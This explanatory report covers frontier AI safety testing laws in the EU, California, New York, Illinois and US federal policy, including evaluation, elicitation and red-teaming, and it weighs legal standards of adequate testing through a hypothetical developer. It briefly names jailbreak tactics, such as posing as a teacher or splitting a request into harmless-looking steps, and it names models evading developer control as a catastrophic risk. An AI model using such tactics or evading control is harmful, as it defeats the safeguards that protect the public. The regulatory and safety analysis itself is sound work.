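# Safety testing laws for frontier AI models: what developers must test, what records they must keep, and how regulators can check them

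## What is a safety testing mandate for frontier models?

A safety testing mandate is a legal rule about how developers must check highly capable AI models for dangerous abilities, usually around the time of release, and what they must do with the findings. These are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on broad data and can perform a very wide range of tasks. Lawmakers call the most capable ones frontier models and define them by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such rules.

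Safety testing mandates address harms that are rare and very large. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. No one can tell from a model's design whether it has these abilities, so developers learn what it can do largely by trying it.

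### From training run to release

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A long first run on text and other data gives the model its general knowledge. The developer then trains it further, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some measure. Engineers save checkpoints, copies of the model at one moment in its training, so that they can compare versions or recover from a fault. By the end, a developer may have dozens of checkpoints of what the public will know as one model.

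Testing can start well before the final checkpoint. A developer may first test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, to see what the model can do without safeguards, and then test again with safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities, such as refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring. The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom and on what terms.

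Two of Anthropic's releases in 2025 show how test results feed into that decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) quotes the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a public document describing the model and its tests. In it, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, which it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In May, the company added these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because, after testing, it could not rule out that the model needed them.

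Under California's SB 53, a developer releases, or "deploys", a model when it lets an outside party use, modify, copy or combine it with other software. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff, which the statute treats separately. After release, developers may retrain a model, loosen or tighten its filters and connect it to new tools. Some of these changes affect what users can do without altering the weights. California requires a new transparency report, the public document that accompanies a release, for a "substantially modified" version. Each large developer explains in its frontier AI framework, its own published rules, how it decides when a modification is substantial.

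### Evaluation, adversarial testing and elicitation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To learn whether a model could give expert help with a biological weapon, testers might write questions that trained virologists find hard, ask both the model and the virologists, and compare the scores. Bommasani and colleagues cite a result in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Such a score measures knowledge, so someone still has to argue that this knowledge would help a person make a weapon. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that exam-style tests can be a poor proxy for what a model does in actual use.

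Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make a model do harm or break its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester might pose as a chemistry teacher or split the request into steps that look harmless individually. This tests how well the safeguards work, which an evaluation of knowledge cannot do, because a model's knowledge of nerve agents doesn't determine how reliably it refuses to share it.

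Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a practice server in one attempt out of five. If testers allow ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer could truthfully report either 20% or 89% for the same model on the same task. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also describes the elicitation behind it. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" and the means of eliciting capabilities as limited.

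### Five duties that a law can impose separately

A safety testing mandate can require a developer to test a model, document the tests, keep the records, give them to a regulator on request, and not release the model if the results are bad. A legislature can enact any of these requirements without the others.

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Tamarack, has a new model that can guide a novice through the hard parts of making a toxin. If the law requires only testing, Tamarack can comply by running the evaluation without recording the result, and no outsider will be able to establish what its staff saw. If the law requires only documentation, Tamarack must write up any tests it runs, but it need not run any. If the law requires only retention, Tamarack may not delete its test files, but it need not have created any, and officials have no right to read them.

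If the regulator gains a power to demand documents and nothing else changes, Tamarack only has to hand over what exists, which might be a two-line email saying that the toxin results looked fine. A ban on releasing dangerous models applies even if Tamarack never tests its model. Tamarack could then break the ban without knowing it, and a prosecutor would have to prove the danger without evidence from the company's files. If the law imposes every duty except the ban, Tamarack can test thoroughly, write a frank report, store it, hand it over on request and release the model even if the tests show it is dangerous.

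Real statutes combine the duties unevenly. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers both testing and record-keeping in the phrase "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". California's five-year retention rule covers only the information that developers redact from their published documents, which is much less than the full test record. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets no test score above which release becomes unlawful, but it lets the state attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A promise in that framework to hold back a dangerous model therefore has legal force.

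The first US federal attempt came close to requiring only that companies hand over information. In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defense, to have the Commerce Department collect information from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models. The companies were to report their training activities, their protection of model weights and their red-team results. NIST, a federal standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, but a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order's definition covered models with dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards,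 which settled a question that later debates have reopened.

These duties lasted less than fifteen months. On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the order that imposed them, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, most of them unrelated to AI. A June 2026 order took up some similar tasks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's oversight of models as voluntary and stopping short of formal licensing.

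### Which models and which companies

The 2023 order provisionally applied its reporting rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. California and New York also use the 10²⁶ threshold, and they count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, a model whose developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

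The EU threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to belong to the systemic-risk category, to which the testing duties apply. The Commission can also place a model in that category by its own decision. Its question-and-answer document puts the cost of training at this scale in the tens of millions of euros.

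The US states also consider company size. They class a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. In California and New York, the heavier duties fall only on large developers. A well-funded laboratory that has trained an enormous model but sold almost nothing therefore doesn't have to publish a framework or summarize any risk assessment. It must still publish information such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

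To address opponents' concerns, SB 53's drafters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York first defined large developers by computing power, then adopted California's revenue test. Revenue indicates fairly well which developers can afford compliance staff, but it is a weak guide to which models are dangerous.

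Computing power is a better proxy, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but its relationship to a model's abilities is changing. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and cite DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that a given level of performance takes less computation than it used to. If that continues, models below a fixed threshold will have dangerous abilities. California's legislators anticipated this problem in SB 53. They included a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk, and they instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

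### Why the evidence sits with developers, and "trust but verify"

An outside researcher usually has the same access as a customer and can test only the released version, through the developer's interface, with the safeguards switched on. The developer has the earlier checkpoints, the version without refusal training, the logs of every test and the results it chose not to publish. Its staff also know best how to draw out the model's full capabilities. Any regulator therefore has to start with the account of a company that profits from releasing the model.

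California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on this problem in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. The following June, Bommasani and colleagues proposed an approach they called "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their systems and safety practices, because they hold the expertise. Others would check the claims through independent evaluations, with legal protection for the evaluators, and through whistleblowers and reports of harm after release. Their report drew on the examples of the tobacco industry, where companies suppressed independent research, and the energy industry, whose internal documents recorded climate risks, but it did not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

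The approach also responds to what they call an evidence dilemma: governments may entrench useless rules if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for proof. Disclosure requirements let governments act early while imposing only a modest burden, and they produce evidence that can help decide whether stricter rules are needed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, reaches a compatible conclusion, that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

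Observers disagree about how much verification California's SB 53 provides for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as an application of the "trust but verify" approach, which trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to check their claims. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the 2025 report, also led this paper, so it is not an outside endorsement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the statute offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The bill's history gives this objection some support. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists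 their removal among the concessions to opponents. Illinois has since enacted a law that requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to review their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

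## Which laws require testing before release?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test them. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and summarize the risk assessments they carry out under it, but don't prescribe any particular test. The US federal government has no statute on the subject, yet in June 2026 it forced two models off the market. As of December 2026, the main regimes and the leading bill in Congress compare as follows.

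| Regime | Status | Must the developer test? | What must it disclose? | Does release depend on the results? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes, including adversarial testing | Test documentation to the regulator on request; a report around release if it signed the Code of Practice | Code signatories apply their own criteria | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
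| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No particular test | Framework; summaries of assessments and results | Only if its framework makes it so | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No particular test | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | No particular test | As in California, plus a yearly audit report | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
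| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | No; it may offer its model for government review | Nothing to the public | Not on paper | None |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committees | No particular test | Framework; assessments, results and audits | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying a suspension |

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Unlike any of the US state laws, the Act makes it illegal to skip the evaluation, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

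The article sets no deadline for developers to finish their tests. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but create no duties, so the requirement to test before release is weaker than the general requirement to test. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

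The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, specifies much of what the article leaves open. Developers that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show it in some other way. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also commit to releasing a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each developer sets its own criteria in advance and decides whether the model meets them.

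Signatories must also send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is not public. It explains how the developer assessed the model and why it decided to release it, and is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it has sent an interim version. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so a developer can file it and release the model on the same day.

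### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. Morrison Foerster finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Illinois uses nearly the same list. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires a large developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, several of which concern testing. The developer must explain how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards based on those assessments, reviews the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model, and uses third parties to assess risk.

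These requirements presuppose that the developer will assess its models somehow, but the developer chooses the method and the pass mark. Suppose Tamarack, the hypothetical developer whose model can help a novice make a toxin, promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial with novices before every release. If it skips the trial, the state attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking the framework. If Tamarack promises only a multiple-choice test about toxins, it can comply by running that test, even if the score is a poor measure of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

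Specific promises therefore expose a developer to more legal risk than vague ones. It is harder to prove that a company broke its promise if it wrote "we will use appropriate evaluations" than if it named its tests. Publication gives developers some reason to be specific, since customers, researchers and journalists can compare frameworks and criticize those that lack detail, but the statutes do not penalize a developer for having a less detailed framework than its competitors.

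The duty tied most closely to release is to publish a transparency report, which a large developer must do before or at the same time as it releases a new model. The report must include summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken under the framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make it easier to verify a developer's claims. The statute encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. It also exempts developers from liability for false statements about risk that they made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

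A developer may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it. New York and Illinois separately require large developers to give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, or on another agreed or reasonable schedule. Again, developers report the assessments they have made, and the law doesn't specify what those assessments must involve.

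#### Start dates

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

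The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, but its requirements for a framework and a yearly independent audit don't begin until 2028. In 2027, large developers' transparency reports must therefore summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This gap matters little for any company that already publishes a framework under California's law.

#### Penalties and registration

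California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the March amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois adopted the same reduced amounts. These sums are small for the companies concerned, since even the smallest company that counts as large would lose at most about 0.2% of its yearly revenue for a first violation in New York. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million.

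The civil penalties section of the Illinois act covers only large developers, so smaller developers cannot be fined under that section for failing to publish their transparency reports. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York or Illinois acts.

New York and Illinois also have a rule that resembles a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file there and has paid a fee toward the cost of oversight. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about the model's abilities or test results. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, and each state can charge $1,000 for each day a company lacks a valid statement. California does not require this filing.

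New York's requirements could grow without another vote by the legislature. DWT notes that the state's Department of Financial Services, an experienced cybersecurity regulator, can make rules to implement the act, while California's responsible agency cannot. Morrison Foerster adds that the department's new AI office may impose further reporting or publication requirements. The office could therefore ask for more detail about the tests developers run, though a power over reporting is a weaker basis for requiring new tests.

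Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal standard as equivalent, and a developer that follows the standard then counts as complying with the state act. The standard must require incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as the state's, and no federal rule currently does. The Trump administration has instead tried to remove state AI laws. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

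### The voluntary federal framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order has no comparable process for biological weapons or for models that escape human control.

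The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This period ends when the partners are due to get access, which may be well before public release. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory license, permit or preclearance requirement.

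Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at White House meetings, reported that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, a developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a near-final version would make the findings more relevant to the released product but leave the developer less time to fix any problems.

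Axios reports that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a significant gap because a developer can shut off a closed model if someone discovers a danger after release, but can't recall downloaded copies of an open one. Developers can therefore act on a bad test result with full effect only before they release an open model.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry don't know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that this had not changed in September. That month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's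 secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Classifying some of the material makes sense because publishing hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might show attackers what to try. That reasoning seems to apply less to the definition of a covered model, which companies need in order to know whether the framework covers them.

### The June export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to stop the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April, and later offered Claude Fable 5 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users and restored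 them on 1 July.

OpenAI's next release followed a similar course. On 26 June, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was limiting access at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release in early July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

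That article, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning think tank, argues that these actions together amount to a licensing system. In his account, the president now controls the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, all without explicit authority from Congress. Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His main concern is that there are no published rules and no check on the president. Officials could favor a company with political connections or demand changes to a model's political content, and outsiders might never learn of it. Conner (2026) returned to the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal website Lawfare while the framework was still secret.

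Critics with different politics reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really created an involuntary approval regime, and treated the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the result "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", but agreed with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It also suspected the action was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) described the order as part of a wider pattern of governing through broad executive discretion rather than ordinary rulemaking.

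No public document requires developers to wait for government approval before releasing a model. But they have good reason to treat the next official request as more than a suggestion, because the government has shown that it can remove a model from the market, and a competing developer accepted a restricted launch two weeks later. Both events happened before officials completed the framework in August, so they are weak evidence that it works as a licensing system.

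The June actions made release depend on official consent in at least two cases, but they did not create a testing requirement that other developers could follow. A license normally has conditions that an applicant can read and try to meet. In this case, nobody outside the government and the participating companies knows which test a model would have to take, or what score it would need, to avoid what happened to Fable.

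### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress, H.R. 9925, would replace much of this arrangement. Six House members from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the House sent it to two committees. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one sponsor, Representative Scott Peters, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

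The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows the states' basic design and adds further requirements. Every frontier developer would publish its risk assessments and their results when it released a model. Large developers would also publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because this revenue threshold is lower than the states', it would cover some heavily funded laboratories that the state laws treat as small.

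The bill doesn't name the tests itself, but would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary could refuse to accept a multiple-choice test as an adequate method, which would address the weakness that Tamarack could exploit under state law.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months on whether their risk management was adequate. To get a license, the organization would submit its benchmarks, metrics and methods to the Under Secretary. The bill defines risk management as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against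 a small chance of mass death. Testing can inform that judgment, but it can't determine how much weight to give each side.

The bill would also explicitly allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary could act without a failed test. If the department had published relevant assessment methods, it would have to apply them before making a final order, but the Secretary could issue a provisional order first. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and the developer could challenge it in court. Defying an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and a willful violation up to ten years in prison.

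This would become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause looks like a response to the June export controls, and it would give a company in Anthropic's position a hearing and a way to go to court. But an administration may be able to avoid the clause easily by justifying a restriction on some other national security ground and arguing that the clause doesn't apply.

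The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois acts. Developers and states could disagree over whether "new" covers duties that already exist. The preemption section has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. If courts read the section broadly, the state duties would end months before the federal ones began.

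### Other countries

Since August 2023, China has required providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm with the authorities before releasing a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This covers many services, regardless of how much computation went into the model. Chinese standards set numerical pass marks for these assessments, but they mostly concern the content of a model's answers, including political content.

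South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the EU's Article 55, requires a risk assessment rather than only a summary of whatever the company did. Under the act, in force since 22 January 2026, developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computation (10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the US states) must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

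Australia has a proposal for independent evaluations of AI models but no law requiring them. In the United Kingdom, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers. In December 2026, the UK business secretary opposed making such testing mandatory.

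## What counts as reasonable safety testing?

Lawmakers and companies have used or proposed six standards for judging whether a developer has tested a model well enough, and the same tests can meet one standard but not another. Depending on the standard, the developer must take reasonable care, avoid creating an unreasonable risk, match the state of the art, follow its own framework, reach a fixed pass mark, or argue from evidence that the release is safe.

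Suppose Tamarack is preparing a new model and doesn't know whether it could help a novice make a toxin. Its staff give the model a multiple-choice exam on toxins, and it outscores specialists. Testers then spend 100 hours attacking the model's safeguards and find a disguised request that always gets through. Engineers patch the flaw, but nobody checks whether the patch works.

Tamarack also considers a $2 million trial in which novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps in making a toxin. Half the novices would have the model's help, and the other half would have only a search engine. One of Tamarack's three main competitors runs such trials. Tamarack skips the trial and releases the model. It had committed in its framework to an exam and 100 hours of adversarial testing, and it did both.

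### Reasonable care

Under ordinary negligence law, people and companies must take the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances, and they must pay for the harm they cause if they don't. Plaintiffs can try to apply this rule to AI developers without any new statute. For example, two of the ten counts in Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

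SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a similar duty on frontier model developers by statute. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and, before release, assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards. They would also have been subject to outside audits. In August 2024, the bill's drafters replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar "reasonable care". Newsom agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill's approach was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

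Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner was negligent if B was less than P × L. Since a precaution rarely removes the whole risk, the useful version counts only the probability it removes:

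B < (reduction in P) × L

Tamarack's trial would cost $2 million, so it would break even if it lowered the probability of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 500. If it lowered the probability by 1 in 200, it would prevent $5 million of harm on average, and Tamarack should have run it. At 1 in 10,000, it would prevent only $100,000, and Tamarack could reasonably skip it.

Nobody knows which side of that line the trial is on. A test reduces risk only if it reveals a problem that the developer then fixes, so the reduction depends on three uncertain numbers. An expert for the victims might estimate a 2% chance that the untested model would cause the disaster, a 50% chance that the trial would reveal the danger, and a 50% chance that Tamarack would then prevent it. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 200 chance that the trial would prevent the disaster. Tamarack's expert might put the numbers at 0.1%, 20%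 and 50%, which gives 1 in 10,000. No frontier model has caused a disaster on this scale, so neither expert can base an estimate on past disasters.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. A pandemic could cost far more than $1 billion. If the loss would be $100 billion, reducing its probability by even 1 in 10,000 would be worth $10 million. Including deaths in the calculation requires assigning them a dollar value. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it weighs safety rules, so 100 deaths would count as a loss of about $1.3 billion.

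The formula gives a much clearer answer for cheap precautions. Checking the patch might take a few testers two days and cost $20,000. Tamarack should check it if doing so lowers the probability of a $1 billion disaster by more than 1 in 50,000, which seems likely when the testers have already found a flaw that works every time. A court could therefore find Tamarack negligent for not checking the patch without deciding whether it needed the trial.

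#### Why industry custom doesn't settle the question

Showing that two of its three main competitors also skip novice trials would not give Tamarack a complete defense, as an older case illustrates. In 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio that could receive the storm warnings, and most tug owners did not supply one. In 1932, Hand's court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He wrote that custom is often good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts have the final word.

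A victim's lawyer would add that the competitor's trials prove such testing is feasible. But the radio in *The T.J. Hooper* was cheap and obviously useful, while researchers still disagree about how well a laboratory trial predicts what a novice could do with a real toxin. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can demand more than the industry does, but the case doesn't establish which AI tests are cheap and useful enough to require.

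SB 1047 would have treated industry custom similarly. Courts would have considered how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of its competitors, how good the protocol was, and how faithfully the developer followed it, but none of these factors would have been conclusive.

The main weakness of a reasonable-care standard is that a negligence case normally starts only after someone has been harmed. SB 1047's largest penalties also required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. The prospect of liability can make a developer more careful beforehand, but less so if the potential damage exceeds what the company could pay. A company worth $10 billion would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one.

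### No unreasonable risk

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it, banned the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that the model committed with little human involvement. SB 1047 contained a similar ban alongside its duty of care. New York removed its ban through amendments in March 2026, before it took effect.

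Whether a developer meets a duty of care depends on what it did, but whether it violated New York's ban depended on how dangerous its model still was. Tamarack could have run every available test and still violated the ban if its model was too dangerous. If the model turned out to be harmless, Tamarack could have complied with the ban without testing at all, although it might have broken the act's other rules, which required developers to publish detailed testing procedures.

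Applying the ban requires a baseline to compare the model with. If a novice could learn the same things from a search engine, releasing the model adds little risk. SB 1047 therefore excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Tamarack's exam can't measure how much the model adds to a search engine, because it scores only the model's answers. The trial would measure this, since half the novices would work with a search engine alone. Without that evidence, both the state and Tamarack would struggle to prove their case about whether the risk was unreasonable.

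The word "unreasonable" also leaves open how much danger the model's benefits can justify. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 billion loss costs $100,000 on average, far less than a popular product is worth. Many people would still object to a company taking a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100 people when those at risk had no say.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticized California's SB 53 for lacking verification, preferred New York's original approach because it gave the public recourse against a company that failed to protect it. But the ban could also have made it risky for developers to have bad test results, since these would be the state's best evidence against them. Developers may then be better off if they avoid testing, so a legislature that adopts this standard also needs to impose a separate duty to test.

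### The state of the art

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art. This standard is stricter than industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the state of the art was a tug with a working radio, though most owners did without one. The EU's Code of Practice likewise defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

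Industry custom fell far short of the state of the art when the Commission published the code. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. CSET judged the code's measures significantly more rigorous than the best current practice. Its examples of evaluations that developers might use include benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of "human uplift", which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

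Tamarack would be in a weak position under this standard. Its novice trial is a human uplift study, and a competitor's use of the method shows that it is available. The code doesn't require that particular method for every model, so Tamarack could argue that another test gives equally good evidence. That would be hard to argue for a multiple-choice exam, especially one on which the model outscored specialists.

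Under the code, Tamarack would also have to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the estimates with limits it had set in advance. The limits must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. Tamarack could choose generous limits, but couldn't loosen them after seeing an unfavorable result just before launch.

A rising standard makes planning harder. Methods that were state of the art when Tamarack started training may be outdated by release, and experts may disagree about whether a new test is better than the old one. For some dangers, even the best available test is poor, so a developer can meet the standard and still learn little about the danger, as happened with the autonomy of OpenAI's coding model.

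### The developer's own framework

Current US state laws require a large developer to follow its own framework. Tamarack passes easily because it never promised to check its patches or run a novice trial.

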